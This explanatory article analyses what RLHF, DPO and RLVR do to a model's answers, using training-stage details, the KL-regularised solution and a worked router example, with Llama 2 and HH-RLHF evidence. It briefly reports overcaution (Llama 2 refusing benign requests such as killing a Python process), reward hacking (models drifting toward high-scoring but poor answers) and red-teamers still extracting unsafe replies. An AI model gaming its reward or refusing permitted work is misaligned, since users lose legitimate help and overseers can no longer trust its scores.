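# Does RLHF remove low-quality training data or reshape the whole training cycle?

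## What are the stages of training, and what would removing bad data mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after it has learned to produce fluent text. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and the release of ChatGPT later that year made RLHF widely known.

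Two popular explanations of RLHF are loose enough to be true in one sense and false in another. The first is that language models pick up bad habits from bad web text and RLHF removes that text. The second is that RLHF has changed the entire course of training, starting with the choice of web pages. Telling the senses apart requires some knowledge of the order in which developers train a model and the data they use at each stage.

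In a hypothetical forum thread, a beginner asks why his home router keeps dropping the connection, and a regular member replies with a paragraph of insults and an ethnic slur. The reply is public, fluent and correctly spelled.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model. At each point in the text, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. A token is a word or part of a word. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, writes that pretraining usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, and that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they use.

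Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe this filtering in detail in *Olmo 3*, a paper on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rules against spam, adult sites, extreme lengths, stray symbols, repetition and languages other than English cut the collection to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut it to 9.7 billion. A classifier then graded each remaining document for quality, which here means resemblance to instruction data, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. The grades determined how often each document appeared in the final mix. One example drops the lowest-graded 40% of documents and repeats the top 5% seven times. With scientific papers, code and other sources added, the mix came to 5.9 trillion tokens.

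Any of these steps could remove the insulting reply, but it could also get through them all. The rules mostly catch spam and broken text, and the reply is neither. The classifier would probably give it a low grade. If the reply stays in the data, pretraining makes its sentences slightly more probable as a continuation of a question about a router. One post among billions has a tiny effect, but many thousands of similar posts can have a noticeable one.

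Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the right name, then continued with other office-holders and scraps of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model whose preference stage used a method other than RLHF proper, gave two sentences about George W. Bush and stopped.

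Midtraining continues the same next-token training on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining amount. Between a fifth and a quarter of it came from web pages with grades in the top tenth, so this portion excluded posts with low grades. Mathematics, code and question-and-answer text made up much of the rest. About 14% was worked reasoning and instructions with answers, which Ettinger and colleagues included to prepare the model for post-training.

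Post-training covers everything after pretraining and uses much smaller datasets. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the sequence for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts, still trains the model to predict the next token. It mainly teaches the model to reply to a request instead of continuing it.

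The contractors then ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For the router question, a contractor might rank a patient answer above a sneering one without ever seeing the forum post.

These rankings train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

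$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other answer and $r$ the score. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other one, and large when it scores lower. Equal scores imply a 50% chance that either answer is preferred, and a loss of 0.69. If the patient answer scores 2 points higher than the sneering one, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers it is 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the contractor did prefer it and 2.13 if the contractor chose the sneering one.

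*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by convention, so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average. The comparisons don't provide a cutoff score below which text counts as bad. A sneering answer scores low because contractors ranked something else above it, and if both answers to a prompt are abusive, one is still ranked above the other.

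In the reinforcement learning stage, the model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, without human labels. If the model produces a sneer about the router and gets a low score, similar sneers become less likely.

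In their main version, they also mixed in more next-token training on pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the model's results on several public tests. The RLHF stage in that version therefore reused text from the old corpus and trained the model to give it higher probability.

In deployment, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, but developers can use their prompts in the next round of training. For example, most of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models.

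The proportions have shifted since 2022. By Lambert's count, Tülu 3 in 2024 used about a million each of instruction and preference examples. Post-training still takes the smaller share of the work. Training the largest Olmo 3 model took about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for post-training, although Ettinger and colleagues later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days to produce an improved version. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, the RLHF Book puts reinforcement learning at about 5% of total compute.

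### RLHF, DPO and RLVR

Many newer models use one of two related methods instead of RLHF or after it. Results for one method may not hold for another.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs but does without a separate reward model, and the model writes no new answers during training. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with a different quantity in place of the score:

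$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l)\big), \qquad s(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was when training began. An answer's score $s$ is how much more probable it has become since then, on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Lambert, who has used DPO for several open models, calls it far simpler and cheaper than RLHF and estimates that it achieves 80% or more of the final performance.

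Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with automatic checks. A program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on a piece of code, and the result is the reward. This avoids the learned score used in RLHF, which a model can exploit by drifting towards answers that score well without being good. But a program that checks arithmetic can't detect contempt for the person asking, which is the fault in the router reply, so RLVR can change a model a great deal without training directly on that fault.

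The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Findings about it are therefore about modern post-training, and only indirectly about RLHF.

### Where the idea of a clean-up comes from

In the months after ChatGPT's release, popular accounts explained the training pipeline to a wide audience. Karpathy (2023), in *State of GPT*, a talk at a Microsoft conference in May, drew it as four consecutive stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Other explainers from 2023 also labelled the pretraining corpus as low quality and the fine-tuning data as high quality. They described the base model as a monster raised on clickbait, propaganda and conspiracy theories, and the accompanying cartoon showed RLHF as a smiley face worn by the monster.

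The monster behind the face is unchanged in the cartoon, so the cartoon doesn't support the belief that RLHF removes the bad text. That belief is easy to form because a model trained on bad text gives polite answers, which seems to imply that something removed the bad text in between.

Ouyang and colleagues also attributed the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. If they are right, RLHF partly corrects a problem that does not come from bad data, and even a base model trained on flawless data would answer a question about a router with three more questions about routers.

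### What "removes bad data" could mean

Removing bad data literally means deleting documents from the corpus. RLHF cannot do this, because pretraining ends before contractors start comparing answers, and reinforcement learning uses prompts and the model's own answers. A search of Olmo 3's released pretraining data for the router reply would return the same result before and after post-training. Developers instead use filters to delete enormous numbers of documents before training begins.

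A more serious claim is that RLHF erases the documents' influence on the weights. To test this, experimenters could train one model on the whole corpus and another on the same corpus without a given class of bad documents, put both through identical RLHF, and compare them. If RLHF erases the documents' influence, the two models should be indistinguishable, even under tests that go beyond ordinary conversation. For example, both should assign the same probability to the exact wording of the router reply, and further training on a handful of insults should bring back the sneering tone equally fast in both. A single post is too small for such a test, so experimenters have to work with whole classes of text.

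RLHF comes after pretraining, but it could still erase what the model learned from bad data, because reinforcement learning changes the weights. Its design gives some reason to doubt that it does. The penalty keeps the model close to its SFT starting point, and the main InstructGPT version also mixed in pretraining text, which directly counteracted forgetting.

RLHF might also only suppress answers that resemble the bad documents, making them rarer. If so, a model asked the router question a thousand times before RLHF and a thousand times after would give fewer insults the second time, whatever remains in the weights. Ouyang and colleagues measured something similar. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. Because the baseline was the original GPT-3, the 25% figure combines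 the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning, and it holds for one kind of instruction.

Erasure would normally also cause suppression, but a model can stop producing insults in everyday use and still retain what it learned from them. Even strong evidence that a model's answers have improved therefore does not show whether that learning remains in its weights.

### What "reshapes the whole cycle" could mean

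The two possibilities in the question are compatible. RLHF could leave the influence of every training document intact in one model and still lead developers to remove low-quality documents before training the next.

The narrowest claim about reshaping, that RLHF changes the model beyond the answers it trained on, is true in some form. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, but Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. After RLHF, the model also did worse on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French, an unwelcome side effect that they called an "alignment tax". If the claim holds for the router example, a model whose contractors compared only English answers would also be less insulting in Spanish, or in the middle of a simulated forum thread.

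Researchers disagree about how deep these changes go. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper on fine-tuning with few examples, proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which format to use. The RLHF Book accepts that the base model determines most of the potential but rejects the idea that post-training is superficial. It cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when the Allen Institute for AI redid the post-training and changed almost nothing else. That gain came from post-training as a whole, so it does not show how much RLHF contributes.

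A wider claim is that RLHF and its successors change what developers put into the earlier stages. Olmo 3's developers, for example, put instruction data into midtraining, and they judged candidate midtraining mixes partly by fine-tuning the resulting models and running the post-training tests on them. They also used chatbot conversations as examples of good text for their quality classifier. If plans for the finished assistant shape the corpus in this way, the router reply would be at risk of being removed long before any contractor ranks an answer, because it looks nothing like what an assistant should write. This effect would again come from post-training in general rather than RLHF in particular, since Olmo 3's preference stage used DPO.

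The broadest claim is that text from RLHF-trained chat models becomes training data for later models, either because developers generate it on purpose or because they crawl it from the web. The router reply would then stay in the archive, and the next crawl would collect it along with a growing number of courteous answers to the same question. Insults would make up a smaller share of the corpus even though nobody had deleted any. No study of a single model before and after RLHF could detect this effect, because it appears only across generations of models.

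## How does RLHF make poor answers rarer?

The reinforcement learning stage trains the model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the reference model it started from. An exact formula for the best balance between the two gives each answer's new probability in terms of its old probability and its score. The formula therefore describes what RLHF would do to bad answers if training worked perfectly.

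### The objective and its solution

A model $\pi$ writes the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. RLHF searches for the model that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

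The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model writes to the training prompts. The second is the penalty, averaged over the same prompts. The KL divergence is zero when the model gives every answer the same probability as the reference model, and it grows as the model gives more probability to answers that the reference model rarely wrote. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given increase in the divergence.

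*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why the KL penalty is essential. Without it, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model is perfect.

To find the best model with the penalty in place, fix one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. Both terms are averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into one sum:

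$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing by their total, $Z$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

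In terms of this new distribution, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

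*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits this result partly to work from 2007, before today's language models. The result requires $\beta$ and all the reference probabilities to be above zero, as *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states explicitly. Nobody can calculate the solution directly for a real model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, so PPO approaches the solution by trial and error.

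DPO aims for the same solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. The DPO loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so the unknown $Z$ cancels, as *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) shows. In the ideal case, the formula's consequences therefore apply to DPO as well as RLHF. They apply to RLVR only when developers keep the KL penalty, with the program's result as the reward.

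### A worked example

Suppose the reference model has three possible replies to the beginner's question about his router: a good one that explains the likely fault, a middling one that is polite but vague, and a junk one that insults him. The model gives these replies with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the reward model scores them 2, 1 and −1.

With $\beta = 1$, the good reply gets a weight of $0.2 \times e^{2} \approx 1.478$, the middling one $0.5 \times e^{1} \approx 1.359$ and the junk one $0.3 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.110$. The weights sum to $Z \approx 2.947$, and dividing each weight by $Z$ gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the results for two weaker penalties.

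| Reply | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.9999 |
| Middling | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.252 | 0.0001 |
| Junk | −1 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.003 | about 10⁻¹³ |

With $\beta = 1$, the compromise in the table scores 1.08 on the objective, higher than either extreme. Staying at the reference probabilities earns an average reward of 0.6 with no penalty. Always giving the good reply earns a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of about 1.61, which leaves 0.39.

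The reference model gives two good replies for every three junk ones. The good reply scores 3 points higher, so with $\beta = 1$ RLHF multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{3}$, or about 20, raising them to roughly 13 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is $e^{6}$, about 403, and the odds reach 269 to 1. Only the difference in scores matters, so adding 10 points to all three rewards would change nothing. Human comparisons are therefore enough to set the rewards, even though they determine only differences.

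The middling reply also becomes less common, although its reward is positive. Its share falls slightly with $\beta = 1$, by half with $\beta = 0.5$, and almost to zero with $\beta = 0.1$. An answer becomes more common only if its factor $e^{r/\beta}$ exceeds $Z$, the average factor over everything the reference model would write. RLHF therefore moves probability from lower-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones, without a separate mechanism for junk. Junk loses the most proportionally because it scores lowest.

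### What the solution leaves in place

For any finite reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ is above zero, so the junk reply always has some chance of appearing. With $\beta = 0.5$, someone who asked the model the router question a thousand times would get about three sneers on average, with a 94% chance of at least one. In a product with millions of users, even a reply this rare can reach many people.

The same multiplication prevents RLHF from producing an answer to which the reference model gives a probability of zero, because the new probability is also zero. Real language models give almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, so few answers are ruled out entirely, but very unlikely ones are hard to make common. An answer with a reference probability of one in a trillion needs a score about $28\beta$ above the others to become common. The model would also have to write that answer during training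 before the reward model could score it, and it almost never would.

RLHF doesn't change the relative probability of answers with equal scores. If the reference model is twice as likely to give one civil reply as another, and the reward model scores them equally, the trained model will also be twice as likely to give the first. Patterns from pretraining that raters neither like nor dislike therefore carry over.

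The ideal update is reversible. Anyone who knew the rewards could multiply each answer's new probability by $e^{-r/\beta}$, rescale, and recover the reference model's distribution, including the original probabilities of poor answers. The update suppresses those answers, but the old distribution remains implicit in the new one. The formula can't show what happens inside a trained network, however, because it describes only the probabilities of answers, and many different settings of the weights could produce the same probabilities.

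The calculation includes no training documents. The insulting forum post affects it only through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which stays fixed during RLHF. The objective also covers only the prompts that developers use in training. If none of them involves continuing a forum argument, the objective sets no target for doing so, and the model's behaviour there depends on how far its training on other prompts generalises.

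### RLHF as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues offer a second interpretation of the solution, as a Bayesian update. Such an update starts with a prior, a set of probabilities that reflects earlier knowledge. Multiplying each probability by how well its hypothesis fits new evidence, then rescaling the results, gives the posterior. In RLHF, the reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

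The comparison is exact when the rewards are never positive, because $e^{r}$ then lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$, the solution is the distribution of the reference model's answers given that they are inoffensive.

The router example fits this scheme once 2 is subtracted from every reward, which gives 0, −1 and −3 and leaves the solution unchanged. An editor screening the reference model's replies would then keep 100% of the good ones, 37% of the middling ones and 5% of the junk. The surviving replies would be 50% good, 46% middling and 4% junk, as in the table. With $\beta = 0.5$, the editor is stricter and keeps only 14% of middling replies and 0.2% of junk.

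An absolute ban requires a different kind of evidence. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never curse. If a rule multiplies the probability of every cursing answer by 0 and of every other answer by 1, the resulting model never curses, and its other answers stay as likely relative to each other as before. An ordinary reward model can't impose such a rule because its scores are finite.

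In the Bayesian reading, the model after pretraining and SFT is the prior, and human preferences are new evidence about which answers to give. This evidence updates the prior but doesn't change the data that formed it, so RLHF starts from whatever the model has already learned from good and bad text.

Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that maximising reward without the KL term makes models degenerate, whereas a related method that matches a target distribution without reinforcement learning gets comparable results. Their argument is about how best to describe and design the method, and the formula for the ideal solution is the same under either description.

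### How real training departs from the ideal

If a network cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly, training looks for the closest distribution it can represent, a procedure called variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof behind the RLHF solution is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference in general. The proof identifies the target but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

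In practice, developers stop training long before then. The best-documented case is *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a family of open models from Meta. After putting the rewards on a standard scale, Touvron and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones in the PPO stage. With $\beta = 0.005$, a one-point lead in reward would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits, so the full solution would be close to the collapse the penalty is meant to prevent. But the Llama 2 chat models still gave varied answers, so training must have ended far from that solution. Touvron and colleagues ran PPO for 200 to 400 rounds and used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

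Stopping training early therefore partly replaces the KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which an explicit KL penalty raised the reward-model score at a given KL distance from the starting model, but not the true reward. It suggests that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance, and expresses doubt that the formal Bayesian result holds when early stopping replaces them. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account also doesn't explain why the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF at Anthropic.

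The rewards are also uncertain. Llama 2 had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. When annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, the safety model scored that answer higher in 94% of safety comparisons, and the helpfulness model did so in 81% of helpfulness comparisons. When the annotators saw a negligible difference or were unsure, both rates fell to about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A reward model is thus much more reliable at detecting gross failures than at ranking decent answers. The formula applies the same exponential to both kinds of reward difference, so a chance difference between two good answers also changes their odds.

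### The vanishing tail in Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues offer the best-known illustration of bad answers becoming rarer. They plotted the distribution of reward-model scores for the chat model's answers after SFT and in successive RLHF versions. The distribution shifts toward higher scores, and its low end thins out. They comment that "the worst answers are progressively removed".

Hired annotators wrote the answers in that low end. Touvron and colleagues had collected 27,540 demonstrations for SFT, and they explain that annotators vary widely in writing skill, so a model that imitates all of them also learns to imitate the poor examples. The same people are more consistent when they choose between two answers, so the reward model soon learns to score the weak ones low. The account is persuasive, but it concerns flaws that entered during SFT and isn't evidence that RLHF removed anything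 the model had learned from web pages.

A plot of sampled answers can show only that low-scoring answers had become rare, as the formula predicts, so "removed" doesn't mean that they had become impossible. The early RLHF versions used rejection sampling, and PPO was added only after the fourth version, so reinforcement learning in the narrow sense can't explain the whole decline in low scores.

Reward-model scores are also a weak test of training that aims to raise those scores. When *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO runs on the same 7-billion-parameter model with four different reward models, the run with the highest reward during training produced the worst final model, and the run with the lowest produced the best. Touvron and colleagues did check their scores against other judgements, and ratings by three annotators broadly matched the reward models. With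 GPT-4 as judge, the final chat model still beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons, although the margin was smaller than under Meta's own reward models. The improvement was therefore real, but the plot can't show how large it was.

The paper's toxicity results are more striking. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for hateful statements about minority groups, 24.60% of the 70-billion-parameter base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% of the chat version's. Meta had deliberately left toxic documents in the pretraining data, so the drop didn't come from removing them. But, as with InstructGPT's toxicity figure, the baseline model had no SFT, so the drop reflects both SFT and RLHF, including fine-tuning specifically for safety.

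People who tried to provoke the chat model could still get bad answers. Touvron and colleagues asked experts to attack successive versions and counted the prompts that made the model violate its safety guidelines. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 such prompts per person per hour, so an expert still needed only a little over two hours, on average, to find one.

Comparisons alone don't provide a cutoff, so the developers had to supply one. If the safety model scored an answer below 0.15, or if the prompt was tagged as one that might invite unsafe answers, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score as the reward. On test data, 89% of the answers below the cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. Catching the rest depended on tagging risky prompts.

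### A topic filter

In *How RLHF actually works*, a 2023 post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert described the effect of RLHF in similarly limited terms, as "a topic filter" with some "gentle bug squashing". To create preference data for the filter, developers collect prompts that the model should refuse, pair the model's answer to each with a standard refusal, and mark the refusal as better. The bugs are faults that any rater notices at once, such as repeated phrases, silly formatting or a reply that ignores the last message.

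Lambert also thought that RLHF didn't correct subtle factual errors or give the model new basic abilities such as programming. Both limits fit the formula. Raters who don't check facts can't create a score difference between a right date and a wrong one, and an answer that the reference model almost never writes has almost no probability to multiply.

Within a year he had partly changed his mind, arguing in *How RLHF works, part 2* (2024) that RLHF does more than its reputation as mere style transfer suggests. He quoted Meta's developers as saying that Llama 3 sometimes produced a correct line of reasoning but didn't reliably select it, and that training on preferences with PPO and DPO taught it to do so. This too shifts probability towards answers the model could already write, but here it improves reasoning and code as well as style. Both posts are an experienced practitioner's interpretation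 and contain little measurement of their own.

A topic filter can also catch harmless questions. Lambert mentions that Llama 2 had trouble with requests about "killing" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their safety tuning sometimes makes the model decline reasonable requests. In terms of the formula, the reward model scored a refusal above a useful answer, and training made the useful answer rarer.

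### Errors in the preference data

RLHF can only suppress what the reward model scores low, and the reward model learns its scores from human judgements that are often inconsistent. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed in more than a quarter of comparisons. Korbak and colleagues cite two other early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with the researchers who had hired them 77% and 63% of the time. Some of that disagreement reflects differences of taste, but some labels are plainly wrong.

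The most closely audited collection is HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022. It consists of pairs of chatbot answers, with a label for the one that was more helpful or less harmful. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each of 76,256 training pairs, four times per pair. GPT-4's choice contradicted the label at least three times in 20,938 pairs (27%) and exactly twice in another 2,368. In 634 pairs, the answer labeled as better was toxic, including one that tells a user to "get a new mom".

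A more recent audit, in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), found fewer errors with a different method. It used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine each pair next to a similar pair whose label seemed to contradict it. Gemini marked 14.9% of a random sample of 1,490 pairs as faulty, compared with 32.4% of pairs that an automatic screening method had flagged as suspicious. In some of the faulty pairs, raters had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

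The 27% and 15% figures both measure disagreement with a language model, so neither is a firm error rate. GPT-4 was instructed to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, which the original annotators may not have done. Song and colleagues also had models from three companies judge their test pairs, and all three gave the same verdict on only 48%. Still, the audits establish that wrong labels are common in a dataset that much research depends on.

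If some labels are wrong at random, RLHF still makes junk rarer, but by less. In the router example, a gap of 3 points means that raters prefer the good reply to the junk one about 95% of the time. If 15% of the labels were flipped at random, the recorded preference would fall to about 82%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.5 points. With $\beta = 1$, the odds in favour of the good reply would rise by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 20, and would end at roughly 3 to 1 instead of 13 to 1.

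Song and colleagues used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with the errors left in, then tested it on its own training pairs. It favoured the answer labelled as better in 71% of the clean pairs but only 41% of those with faulty labels. The many consistent labels had outweighed the wrong ones, so the model often learned the opposite of a faulty label. This helps explain why repairing the training labels raised accuracy on the full test set only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%. The comparison used a single training run for each version of the data.

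Liu and colleagues also found that DPO worked better on cleaned data, though they used two older, smaller models and measured the improvement by another reward model's scores. Their PPO experiments, which are RLHF proper, gave similar results. Human judges compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones. The model trained with the least accurate of the four reward models won 51% of these comparisons and lost 25%, while the one trained with the most accurate won 80% and lost 2%.

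Whether a preference pair is bad may depend on the model being trained. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each pair helped or harmed a given model under DPO, and found that a pair that helps one model can harm another. Training on 50% to 64% of the data, selected to suit the model, gave an average win rate 13.58 points higher than training on all of it. The selection filters out more than mislabelled pairs, so this result doesn't conflict with the small gain from repairing labels.

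### Tastes that raters share

Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out, but a bias that most raters share does not. It enters the reward as if it were quality, and the formula amplifies it. If raters give an answer one extra point for being long, its odds against an equally good short answer rise by a factor of 2.7 with $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 with $\beta = 0.5$. Similarly, if raters favoured answers that agree with the user's opinion, a correct answer that contradicts the user would count as poor, and training would make it rarer.

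In his 2024 post, Lambert describes long-windedness as a common symptom of careless preference training, so common that two automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, introduced corrections for length. Much of the bias toward long answers in open models came from using a language model as the rater. Most popular preference datasets at the time used GPT-4 to pick the better answer in each pair, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and its own style. Methods such as DPO then made that style more probable.

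The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Lambert points out that a model with billions of weights can change a great deal while staying within the permitted distance on the prompts where developers measure it. Extra length is not always a fault. Starling Beta, a chat model trained with a reward model and PPO, gave longer answers than the model it started from and still climbed ten places in a public ranking based on human votes.

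### Loss of variety

Even with perfect labels and unbiased raters, the formula concentrates probability on fewer answers. The router example begins with three replies of unequal frequency, equivalent to 2.8 equally common replies by a standard entropy-based measure. That number falls to 2.3 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.8 with $\beta = 0.5$. Most of the second drop comes from the middling reply becoming rarer, since the junk reply is already rare.

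Touvron and colleagues measured the effect in Llama 2. They gave SFT and RLHF versions of the model 10 creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, and 10 factual ones, such as a question about a capital city. For each prompt, they sampled 25 responses at each of 15 temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model choose less probable words more often) and calculated how much the responses to the same prompt overlapped.

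On creative prompts, the RLHF versions became more varied as the temperature rose, much as the SFT model did. On factual prompts, they kept giving nearly the same response even at high temperatures. This mostly helps when a question has one right answer, but it would hurt if the favoured answer were wrong. The 2023 measurement covers only 20 prompts and one family of models, and because it is based on overlap in wording, it can miss a loss of variety in ideas.

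RLHF can weaken skills that nobody meant to suppress. The third RLHF version of Llama 2, trained by rejection sampling on answers from the version before it, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Touvron and colleagues report that adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data largely solved the problem, but they give no figures. Because this remedy included new training examples, it is unclear whether the model had lost the ability to rhyme or had only stopped using it.

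## Does keeping only good answers do the same work as reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning moves probability from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones. It seems possible to do the same thing more simply by having the model write many answers, discarding the bad ones, and fine-tuning it on the rest. Meta trained the early RLHF versions of Llama 2 this way. If reinforcement learning were only a filter, fine-tuning on the filtered answers should match it.

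The most direct tests of this idea use RLVR, because a program can filter answers exactly by marking them right or wrong. These tests cover mathematics and similar tasks, and only some of their results apply to RLHF.

### Two uses of the same answers

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning in three steps. The model writes several answers to each prompt. A program or reward model scores them, and the developer keeps only the best, which in RLVR usually means the correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the kept answers more likely. The developer can stop there or repeat the steps with the updated model.

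Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek R1, also samples a group of answers to each prompt, but it trains on all of them. Each answer gets an "advantage", which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt.

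Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has more weight in the update than a common one. Rejection sampling gives every correct answer a weight of 1 and every wrong one 0. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) therefore treats rejection sampling as a special case of reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0.

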